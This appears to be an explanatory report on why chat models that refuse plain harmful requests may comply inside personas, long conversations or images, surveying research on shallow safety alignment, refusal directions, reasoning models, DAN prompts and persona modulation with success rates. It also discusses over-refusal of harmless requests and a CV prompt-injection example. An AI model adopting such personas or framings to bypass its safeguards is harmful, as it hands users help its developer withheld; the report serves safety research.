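# Contextual and multimodal jailbreaks: why models that refuse a plain request may answer it inside a persona, a long conversation or an image

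## What is a jailbreak, and how does a model learn to refuse?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. This report covers chat models, which are large language models that read text (and often images) and answer in text. Developers train them to refuse requests such as those for working malware or instructions to build a weapon. Current models refuse most such requests when a user asks directly, but they may answer the same request when it is placed inside a persona, a long conversation or an image.

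Suppose, as a harmless example, that a developer has trained a model to refuse only requests for a lemonade recipe. A user makes a plain request, asking for the recipe in one message of ordinary text with no other context, and the model refuses. The user could ask for the same recipe in other ways. They could tell the model to play a stallholder in a story and have another character ask the stallholder for the recipe. They could start with the history of summer drinks, move on to why lemon goes well with sugar, and ask about quantities only in the sixth message, when nobody has typed the word "lemonade" for some time. Or they could send a photograph of a full jug with the caption "How do I make this?", so that neither the picture nor the caption contains the whole request.

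The stallholder belongs to the persona family of jailbreaks, in which the prompt tells the model to adopt a character or role. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) studies an especially clean version, a template that puts a persona, a scenario and answering instructions around a request whose wording stays fixed. This added text is the role-play wrapper. Because the request stays in plain view with the same wording, any change in the answer must come from the wrapper.

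The six-message conversation is an example of accumulated context, where earlier material makes the model more likely to answer the request. A single very long prompt can have the same effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test for this kind of jailbreak. Staff specify an imaginary user's persona, aims and tactics, and a second Claude model writes that user's messages. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation.

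The jug and its caption are an example of the third family, image with text. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, note that a combined input can be harmful even when each part looks harmless alone. The picture can also contain the entire request as written words, which makes it a typographic image. Attackers can mix the families too, for instance by putting a persona into a picture.

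### How training produces refusal

A chat model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the developer feeds a neural network a large amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. According to Anthropic, the text for Fable 5.1 came from the public internet, public and private datasets, and other models. The resulting model, called a base model, continues documents. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as an exam paper would, and the training objective does not reward it for refusing.

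Instruction training comes next. The developer goes on training the model, now on requests paired with good answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that this training drives down:

loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request, yₜ is the answer's token at position t, and π is the probability the model assigns to that token, given the request and the answer so far. The loss falls as the example answer becomes more probable, so the model learns to imitate the examples.

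The simplest safety training uses this same method but adds harmful requests paired with refusals, which the model also learns to imitate. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites a 2023 result by Bianchi and colleagues that when refusals made up only about 5% of the examples, that was often enough for safe answers to about 95% of harmful prompts. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), which compares how different training methods build refusal, used a larger share, with 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 harmless ones, on base models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The model has to generalize from a modest set of examples to every other way of asking, and jailbreaks exploit the cases where it fails to.

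A second method trains on preferences. For each request, the developer supplies a better and a worse answer, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the worse answer to a harmful request was whatever the model had produced after instruction training, and the better answer was a refusal. The developers compared refusals written by people with refusals the model wrote when told to, and chose the model's. The same stage also trained writing and instruction following, with over 100,000 pairs in all, so safety training is not always a separate stage.

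Outsiders know much less about the strongest models. Anthropic says only that it followed pretraining with "post-training and fine-tuning", aiming for an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's published constitution. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the system card for the successor model that Anthropic released in November and found no meaningful change in the training summary.

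Safety training gives a model a tendency to withhold some information under certain conditions, but does not delete that information. A model that refuses to give the lemonade recipe still contains it. A jailbreak is an attempt to find an input that does not meet the conditions for refusal. During training, Anthropic also has "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack safeguards, and it uses one to play the attacker in some of its security tests.

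### What the model reads

A user's message reaches the model as part of a longer text. The company that runs the product usually puts a system prompt at the front, with instructions about the model's task, tone and limits that the user often cannot see. These instructions can strongly affect whether the model refuses. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 single harmful requests in seven languages, across 16 areas of its usage policy. With no system prompt, 94.67% of the answers were harmless. On the company's consumer site, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, 99.53% were. The model therefore failed on about one request in 19 in the first setting and one in 210 in the second, so a reader needs to know the setting to interpret a model's refusal rate.

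The turns of the conversation follow the system prompt. Between them, the software inserts marker tokens in a set pattern, called the chat template, to show where the user stops and the model begins. Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, has a short closing tag at the end of the user's instruction. Chowdhury and colleagues call the markers that introduce the answer the assistant-start span. The model reads these markers last before it writes, so they are a natural place to look for a decision about refusing.

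Whether a model will refuse often shows in the first word of its answer. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) uses this to score refusal without reading whole answers, by comparing the probability of openings typical of a refusal, such as "Sorry", with that of all other openings.

### Activations, layers and directions

The model turns every token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (34 in one version of Google's Gemma 3, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026)). Each layer updates every vector, partly by using information from other tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation.

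Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. Imagine that they contain two, so that each request is a dot on a sheet of graph paper. Mark the dots for many harmless requests and suppose their average lies at (1, 1). Mark the dots for many harmful requests, with an average at (4, 5). The arrow from the first average to the second runs 3 squares across and 4 up, and is 5 squares long. That arrow is a direction. Researchers find a refusal direction in just this way, by subtracting one average from the other, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the two operations they then perform. Shrink the arrow to length 1, which makes it r = (0.6, 0.8), and write x for the activation of some request:

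adding the direction: x becomes x + αr

removing the direction: x becomes x − (x · r)r

The number α sets the strength of the push. With α = 5, a harmless request at (1, 1) moves to (4, 5), in the middle of the harmful ones. Removal subtracts a request's entire component along the arrow and leaves its position at right angles to the arrow unchanged. A harmful request at (5, 5) has a component of 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7 along the arrow, so removal moves it to (0.8, −0.6).

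Steering means making such edits while the model runs, to test what a direction does. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) removed the refusal direction at every layer and every token while chat models answered 100 harmful instructions. The models had refused nearly all of these instructions before the edit, but afterwards they refused less and produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless instructions. These results are the best evidence that the direction plays some part in causing refusal, since a difference between two averages could reflect any difference between the two groups of requests, including their topics. A single direction is still a simplification, as the title of *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* suggests, and later researchers have found several directions that affect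 refusal.

### How an image enters a language model

A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a vision encoder turns the image into vectors and a projector converts them into a form the language model can use. These join the vectors of the words in a single sequence, which the same layers process.

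The encoder first cuts the picture into small square patches, flattens the pixels of each patch into a list of numbers, and converts that list into a vector. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that the encoder then combines information across patches, so that each vector reflects both local detail and the whole picture. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* reports that in Gemma 3 an image of 896 by 896 pixels yields 64 rows of 64 patches, or 4,096. Averaging neighbouring patches reduces these to 16 rows of 16, so the language model receives 256 vectors per image, each representing an area 56 pixels square.

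In the lemonade example, the photograph of the jug becomes 256 vectors and the caption becomes a handful more. Neither group is a request for the recipe on its own, and the request forms only as the model's layers combine them. A typographic image, by contrast, contains all the words of the request, but the model receives them as patches of pixels rather than text tokens, so a filter that reads only the typed message will miss them.

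One common way to train the projector, according to *LatentLens* (2026), is to use captioned pictures and apply the same next-token loss as before to the words of the caption. These examples teach the model to describe what it is shown, but not to refuse, unless the developer adds examples of refusal. Jain and colleagues observe that safety training is commonly strongest for text.

### Success rates, judges and guards

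The usual measure of a jailbreak is its success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which it gets a harmful answer. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a standard measure, along with the number of queries and the time an attack needs.

The judge is the person or model that decides which answers count as harmful help. Judges differ in strictness. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (2026) tested 7,826 harmful requests and counted an apparent success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Anthropic deliberately graded answers to single requests conservatively, flagging many that discouraged the harmful act but went into procedural detail. The same answer could easily receive different verdicts under these two rules.

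Success rates also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. In a best-of-k count, an attack counts as successful if any of its k attempts succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts on the same request are seldom independent, so the actual rise may be smaller, but best-of-20 and single-attempt rates still aren't directly comparable.

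A guard classifier is a separate model, or a detector on the main model's activations, that screens inputs or outputs for harm. It is separate from the main model's own training, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) illustrates by presenting one underlying model under two names. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available to organisations that apply for access. Many published tests leave out the guards, including those that produced the 94.67% and 99.53% figures above.

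Guards can block too much. A July 2026 Anthropic post on the cybersecurity classifiers of Claude Fable 5 describes a "safety margin", a band of harmless or low-risk requests that the classifiers block on purpose so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Trained refusal has the same problem, called over-refusal, in which the model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. In Anthropic's test, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests without a system prompt and 0.34% of them on the consumer site. At least on plain requests, that is a small increase in over-refusal for a gain of almost five percentage points on harmful requests.

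### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Jailbreaks and prompt injections have different victims, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In a jailbreak the attacker is typically the user, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes, and the user wants an answer that the developer trained the model to withhold. In the kind of injection that most worries security specialists, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read for someone else. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter is the victim, and neither the recruiter nor the candidate has asked for anything the model was trained to refuse.

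The trick can work because the model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens. Markers and training make the model more likely to treat some tokens as instructions and others as material to work on, but according to David C, nothing in the model enforces that distinction.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, distinguish jailbreaks from injections by what each attacks. They divide what a model reads into the system prompt, the user's message, and data such as web pages, emails and tool output. The model should obey the first two and use the third only as information. An injection is text from an attacker that overrides the application's or user's instructions, whereas a jailbreak attacks the safety training itself. By this definition, a user can also carry out an injection, for example by getting a translation tool to write code, which breaks only the application's rules. A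 persona prompt sent to a model with no system prompt cannot be an injection, because there is no instruction for it to override.

Some attacks are both jailbreaks and prompt injections, and an image can be used for either. A user who uploads an image containing the text of their own forbidden request is attempting a jailbreak. If a stranger hides an instruction in an image on a web page, and someone's assistant reads the page and obeys, that is a prompt injection.

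## Why can refusal hold for a plain request and fail for the same request in another setting?

Safety training is a fairly small, late addition to a model that can already predict text and follow instructions. On many inputs, the earlier and later training favour different responses. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two ways this can happen, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and tested them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, then leading models. Later researchers have looked for the cause in the first words of the answer and in the model's activations.

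### Competing objectives

Training rewards a chat model for predicting text and following instructions as well as for refusing harmful requests. These goals usually don't conflict, but they can. Suppose a user asks the lemonade model for its forbidden recipe and adds that the answer must open with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Training penalises refusing harmless instructions, and the instruction about the opening is harmless, so the model begins that way. In its training text, a refusal seldom follows such an opening, so the most likely continuation is the recipe.

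If this explanation is right, the content of the added instruction should matter, not just the presence of extra text. Wei and colleagues tested this by varying the instruction. GPT-4 answered 1 of 32 harmful requests when they were asked plainly, 7 when the prompt required an agreeable opening, and 2 when it required a neutral greeting. It answered 8 under rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal, and none when those rules were reversed. These counts are small, and the agreeable opening had no effect on Claude v1.3.

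A persona adds an instruction to stay in character, which can conflict with refusing. Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request inside the role-play prompts that Wei and colleagues tried, and there is some evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. It also refused a harmless control request in the same prompts. Other kinds of jailbreak still worked, and for each of the 32 requests at least one of 28 attacks succeeded. Targeted training seems to have blocked one kind of input and made the model over-refuse somewhat, without removing the conflict.

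### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model that has learned a cipher from the web may understand a request written in it, even if its safety training contained only requests in ordinary English. Mismatched generalisation therefore predicts that refusal will fail when the model can understand an input but never learned to refuse anything like it.

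Wei and colleagues tested this with a standard computer encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 answered 34% of the encoded requests and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, but it generally could not decode the text and 91% of its replies were unclear, so its low rate is not a sign of better safety training.

Later work supports the idea that the coverage of training prompts matters. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that combining techniques can get past a model's safety training even when the model resists each one separately. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) proposes that robustness carries over to new prompts to the extent that their surface changes overlap with those in the training prompts. In its experiments, training models on questions containing reasoning traps improved their resistance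 to jailbreaks in most settings. When explicit safety training was added, the models also refused harmless requests more often.

Neither of Wei and colleagues' explanations predicts exactly which prompts will work on a given model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 small models, controlling most of the differences between them. They pretrained three base models on each of 25 datasets, then gave each base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts and correlated these rates between pairs of models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the prompts had the same relative success on both models.

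| What the two models shared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

Models from two runs on the same data, with the same objectives and safety training, thus had noticeably different weaknesses. The best of 91 jailbreak templates for one model was also the best for the other in 27% of pairs from different runs, compared with 67% of pairs from the same run. The data mattered more for how often a model failed overall. It accounted for about half of the variation between models, though this estimate has a wide margin of error. These models had only a billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and larger models may differ. Still, 0.811 is a strong correlation. Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation can explain why certain kinds of input tend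 to work, but much of the detail seems to depend on chance differences in pretraining.

### Why the first few words matter so much

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changes the start of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment. One piece of evidence comes from the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers forced its answers to begin with an apology and the words "but I cannot". The model had already learned in pretraining how a text continues after a refusal, so safety training could get most of its effect by making that opening likely.

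Qi and colleagues then checked whether real safety training takes this shortcut. They fed harmful answers, token by token, to a safety-trained model and its base model, and compared the probabilities the two gave to the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the safety-trained model's probability for token v, q(v) is the base model's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero when the models agree exactly. For Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, D was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

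A little arithmetic shows why this makes refusal fragile. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(answer | request) = P(opening | request) × P(rest | request, opening)

If these two factors are 0.6 and 0.9 in the base model, the harmful answer has a probability of 0.54. If safety training then cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the probability drops to 0.0009 and the model looks safe. But any input that raises the first factor back to 0.6 also restores the probability of 0.54, because the training did not make the model more likely to refuse later in the answer.

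Ordinary training does little to teach the model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example refusals do not normally start with half a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. When training scores the model's own answers, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces the harmful continuations that would be penalised.

To measure the weakness, Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer and let the safety-trained Llama 2 continue. It gave harmful content in 42.1% of cases when they supplied five tokens and in 57.0% when they supplied forty. They then trained it further on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary harmless examples. The rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%, with only a small loss in general usefulness. After this training, another attack, which appends an optimised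 string to the request, still succeeded on 18 to 19% of requests on two test sets, down from 36.5% and 65.6%. Shallow training therefore explains much of the weakness, but apparently not all of it.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that safety training in stages also suppresses unsafe text further into an answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, it suppressed this text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did, and the models better resisted attacks that supply the opening of the answer.

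### One refusal direction, or several?

The refusal direction offers a way to look for the cause inside the model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues computed it as

r = (1/n) Σ x(hᵢ) − (1/m) Σ x(bᵢ)

where h₁ to hₙ are harmful requests, b₁ to bₘ are harmless ones, and x is the activation at a chosen layer and token. This is the arrow between two averages from the graph-paper example. The researchers used 128 requests of each kind and took activations at the template markers after the request. Each combination of layer and marker gave a candidate direction. They kept the one that did most to reduce refusal when removed and to cause it when added, while changing little else. The method worked in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters.

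On this account, a jailbreak should work by weakening the refusal direction before the answer starts. Arditi and colleagues saw this when they appended an optimised string of text to harmful requests. The string reduced the direction to roughly its level for harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left it high. The parts of the network that contributed most to the direction also switched from drawing mainly on the request to drawing on the string. This result fits the account, but it comes from one small model and one optimised string.

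Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, showed that more than one direction can control refusal. They searched for directions by trial and adjustment instead of subtracting averages, and kept those that controlled refusal with few side effects. They found cones of such directions. On graph paper, a cone is the wedge between two arrows, and every arrow inside it would affect refusal. In the models they tested, the cones had up to five dimensions.

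Several refusal directions could still reflect a single mechanism, even if they are perpendicular. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction could weaken a perpendicular one in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that could each be removed without changing the others anywhere in the network, and found several. In one small Gemma model, refusal weakened further as they removed more of these together, which suggests that the directions affect refusal partly independently. The researchers caution that they used the same target answers in every search, so they may have missed other mechanisms.

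*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The categories had distinct directions, but steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

### Registering harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know what their direction represented. It might represent harm or danger, for example, rather than refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the closing template markers. When the model answered a harmful request, the activations at the end of the request were close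 to those of other harmful requests, but the activations at the end of the prompt were close to those of harmless requests that the model answered. The first position seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse.

In slides on their work, Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2, which means the two are nearly at right angles. They also describe asking a model whether a request to make a cake could cause harm. The model normally answers "No". Strengthening the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", but strengthening the refusal direction doesn't change it. So the refusal direction can make a model decline to give a cake recipe without making it treat the request as harmful.

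It is unclear what "refusal" means in this test. A reader commenting on the researchers' blog post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pointed out that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that their refusal direction might produce the words of a refusal rather than a broader decision to decline. That interpretation fits well with shallow safety training.

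Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. A detector that read the harmfulness signal in the Qwen2 model correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, against 17.8% for the guard classifier Llama Guard 3. The model therefore contained information about the harm that did not trigger a refusal. Not every jailbreak leaves the harmfulness signal strong. *HARC* (2026) describes attacks as suppressing both the harmfulness and refusal directions before the answer begins, and proposes training the model so that the two directions move together.

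*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a similar gap partway through answers. Evidence of harm in the model's activations grew stronger as a harmful answer continued, but it was clear only when the researchers inserted the markers that normally introduce an answer. The signal from the answer's ordinary words was much weaker.

### Which explanation fits which family?

Personas fit the competing-objectives explanation best. The request is still in plain language, so the model should understand it, and the instruction to play a part gives the model something to do other than refuse. The separation of harmfulness from refusal suggests how this conflict might arise inside the model. Chowdhury and colleagues found a matching pattern in role-play, with the signal of harm still strong at the request but weaker where the answer starts. Mismatched generalisation may also contribute, since Claude v1.3's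 resistance suggests that a lack of role-play examples in safety training was part of the problem.

Long conversations are harder to assign to one explanation. The earlier turns already show the model cooperating, so both text prediction and instruction following favour further cooperation. This partly resembles the supplied openings in Qi and colleagues' tests, but each new turn begins with fresh markers and gives the model another chance to refuse. If the user has spread the request over several messages, mismatched generalisation may matter more, since safety training on single requests would not cover requests split this way.

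Mismatched generalisation is the natural first guess for image jailbreaks, because a model may be able to read a request in a picture without having learned to refuse it there. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of jailbreaks on vision-language models, applies both of Wei and colleagues' explanations to these attacks. Both may apply at once when the picture contains a persona.

### Do larger models repair the problem?

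A more capable model might recognise a disguised request that a weaker one would miss, but it can also understand more kinds of disguise. Wei and colleagues saw both effects. Their most successful role-play prompt got answers to 97% of harmful requests from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% from GPT-4. When the requests were encoded, GPT-4 answered far more of them than GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could read them. OpenAI had also given GPT-4 extensive safety training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

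Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not solve either problem, because adding parameters does not remove the conflict between objectives, and new abilities widen the range of inputs safety training must cover. They concluded that safeguards need to be about as capable as the model they protect, since a filter cannot judge a message it cannot decode. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that the smallest model in each family best resisted harmful material planted in its reasoning. Larger models can be safer, but the evidence suggests this depends on their safety training keeping up with their abilities.

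### Does reasoning before answering help?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. In principle, this could help with all of these weaknesses, because the model could restate a disguised request plainly, weigh the instruction to stay in character against a safety rule, and reconsider after a bad start. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) described a training method for this, which the company used on its o-series models. The models learn the text of OpenAI's safety policies and practise reasoning about them before answering.

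*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes a version of deliberative alignment in which one model is trained on another's output. A strong reasoning model receives a request with the relevant policy, and writes its reasoning and an answer. The developer removes the policy from the prompt, filters out poor examples, and trains a second model to imitate the rest. The second model must then recall and apply the policy without seeing it in the prompt. Developers often train the second model further, using a reward model to score its own answers.

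OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the company's reasoning models generally became more robust as they spent longer thinking, and more vulnerable when an attack cut their thinking short. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that more reasoning also made smaller open models more robust against prompt injection and attempts to extract hidden information, but less robust if attackers could see the reasoning.

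Pathmanathan and Huang found that the trained models kept some unsafe behaviour from before training. They paired seven teacher models with six students, none larger than 14 billion parameters. A student's activations tended to be closer to those of its original version when its answer was unsafe than when it was safe. Failure was also often a matter of chance, since for many requests that had drawn an unsafe answer, most of eight new attempts were safe. Choosing the attempt least like the original model cut attack success rates by an average of 28 to 35% on three sets of tests, but scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by about 8% and 11%.

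The most sceptical results on whether reasoning helps with safety come from *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026). They trained a simple detector on the activation at the first token of the reasoning in four open models of 7 to about 20 billion parameters. The detector predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end, much as Zhao and colleagues' account would suggest. Once a model had written the first fifth of its reasoning, the outcome seldom changed. The text sometimes switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards an answer, but 71 to 92% of these switches had no significant effect on the outcome.

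Ri and colleagues also tested six methods of safety training for reasoning models. They chose hard prompts, so the failure rates are higher than they would be in everyday use. One method cut the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-8B answered from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 6.0% to 44.6%. Another had the reverse effect on GPT-OSS-20B, cutting refusals of harmless requests from 44.9% to 14.8% but raising answers to harmful ones from 26.5% to 71.7%. The training mostly changed how readily a model refused, rather than how well it distinguished harmful from harmless requests.

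OpenAI's findings concern different models and attacks, so these findings do not directly contradict them. Ri and colleagues did not test the largest models or long conversations. They found that when a change of course in the reasoning affected the answer, it nearly always shifted it in the direction the text implied. Reasoning can therefore influence refusal, though it rarely did in these models.

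## Which personas and fictional settings weaken refusal, and by how much?

If a persona weakens refusal by giving the model something else to do, the kind of persona should matter. Most of these jailbreaks use a character with no rules, an expert with a professional reason to answer, a story whose characters talk to each other, or an argument for helping, and many combine them. People ask chat models for similar things every day, so a developer cannot simply train a model to refuse all four.

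### Four kinds of framing

An unrestricted-character prompt tells the model to play someone who ignores its developer's rules, so refusing a request means breaking character. Players of games and interactive fiction also want characters who misbehave. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online and found that most were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for role-play and games.

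An expert persona is a character who would plausibly know the answer and discuss it at work. A user might ask the lemonade model to answer as a food scientist training new staff. Developers routinely assign such roles, sometimes with good results. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that expert personas improved answers in five of eight kinds of task, including writing and extracting information.

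A prompt can ask the model to narrate a story in which one character asks for harmful instructions and another gives them. Some prompts nest one story inside another, putting several speakers between the user and the answer. Novelists need models that can write scenes like these, including the villains. According to *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), leading models already play villains less faithfully than good characters, because traits such as deceit and manipulation conflict with their safety training.

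A user can also try to persuade a model without a persona, by giving an emotional reason, citing an authority or arguing that answering would be sensible. Honest users give reasons too, and a model usually can't check them. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites earlier research in which such appeals substantially raised jailbreak success rates and stronger models were sometimes more susceptible than weaker ones.

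*Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that persuasion raised the share of harmful answers on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, from 3.7% to 54.6% on GPT-4o and from 4.8% to 48.1% on the smaller GPT-4o-mini. However, this method also rewrites the request to sound innocuous, so it changes more than a role-play wrapper does.

### "Do Anything Now"

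The best-known unrestricted character is "Do Anything Now", or DAN. The earliest copy that Shen and colleagues found was on Reddit in January 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The prompt gave the model a new name and told it repeatedly that this character did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. Other users soon shared variations that claimed the conversation was exempt from the usual rules, had two characters give opposite answers, or built a fictional world around the request.

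Shen and colleagues tested 55 of these prompts with 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's policies restricted. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the questions when asked plainly and 68.5% inside a jailbreak prompt. The 41.0% is high because the model hardly ever refused some subjects, such as legal and financial advice. On illegal activity, the rate rose from 5.3% to 51.7%, and the model always answered when given the most effective prompt. On political lobbying, the rate fell from 96.7% to 89.6%, mainly because some characters turned down requests that didn't suit their role.

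By November 2023 these prompts had mostly stopped working. Their average success rate on that month's version of GPT-3.5 was 10.3%, and the best prompt's rate had dropped from 99.8% to 47.7%. The model still answered about 41% of the questions when they were asked plainly, so it had become better at rejecting the prompts but not the questions inside them. It also refused to add 1 and 1 when the request was placed inside a prompt that no longer worked.

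This over-refusal led Shen and colleagues to suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the prompts themselves. If so, the safeguard depended partly on the prompts' exact wording, because small changes raised the average success rate to between 27% and 39%.

### Persona modulation

A prompt can also assign the model the persona of someone whose job or opinions would lead them to answer, without mentioning that it should ignore rules. Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, called this persona modulation. They had GPT-4 write personas to suit 43 harmful subjects, collected 45 answers per subject from each of three models, and had GPT-4 judge them.

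| Model | Harmful answers without a persona | Harmful answers with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

The judge missed about a third of the harmful answers, so the true rates were probably higher. But the table may overstate how much the personas weakened refusal, because some of the questions were harmless in themselves, such as how someone might spread their perspective widely. Another was about the roles of men and women in society, and GPT-4 gave a sexist answer when playing a persona. A model could answer either question harmlessly without refusing, which means much of the harm came from the persona. The success rates were among the highest for xenophobia, sexism and disinformation, where a character can express harmful opinions without giving any forbidden instructions.

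In their study of role-play wrappers, Chowdhury and colleagues start with harmful requests that the model refuses when asked plainly. For each one, they also write a harmless request on the same topic and in the same format, and test it in the same wrapper.

Developers have since replaced all the models in the table, but the method still worked on some later ones. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used Shah and colleagues' prompts on three open models, Qwen 3 32B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Across 1,100 pairings of a persona with a question, the models gave harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given only the question. The judge's verdicts matched a human's on 91.6% of 200 sampled answers.

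Again, some questions had harmless answers. For example, organising a boycott would be a reasonable answer to the question of how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment. These results show that persona modulation still worked on models newer than those of 2023, but they don't give a failure rate for the leading models of late 2026.

### From a name to a biography

Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, could not reproduce Shah and colleagues' results because the model they tried kept flagging the prompts as policy violations. They had more success with detailed biographies of characters who would plausibly know the forbidden answer. They first compared these biographies with simpler prompts on 40 questions about physical harm, malware, hate speech and fraud. The table shows how many questions each model answered, including answers with a warning.

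| What the model received | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 1 | 0 |
| Two common names, tested separately | 4 and 5 | 13 and 14 |
| Three names invented for villains, tested separately | 2, 24 and 27 | 31, 29 and 27 |
| A villain's name with the title "Dr." | 4 | 28 |
| A full biography | 38 | 40 |

A name alone could have a large effect, perhaps because the models associate certain names with certain kinds of character. The table offers little support for Collu and colleagues' suggestion that the title "Dr." made its owner seem trustworthy, since Gemini answered about as many questions for the untitled villains and GPT-3.5 treated the doctor like someone with a common name. One name also can't show how much a professional role weakens refusal.

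The biographies did best, but the comparison slightly favours them because each was tested on only the ten questions that matched its character's speciality, while each name was tested on all 40.

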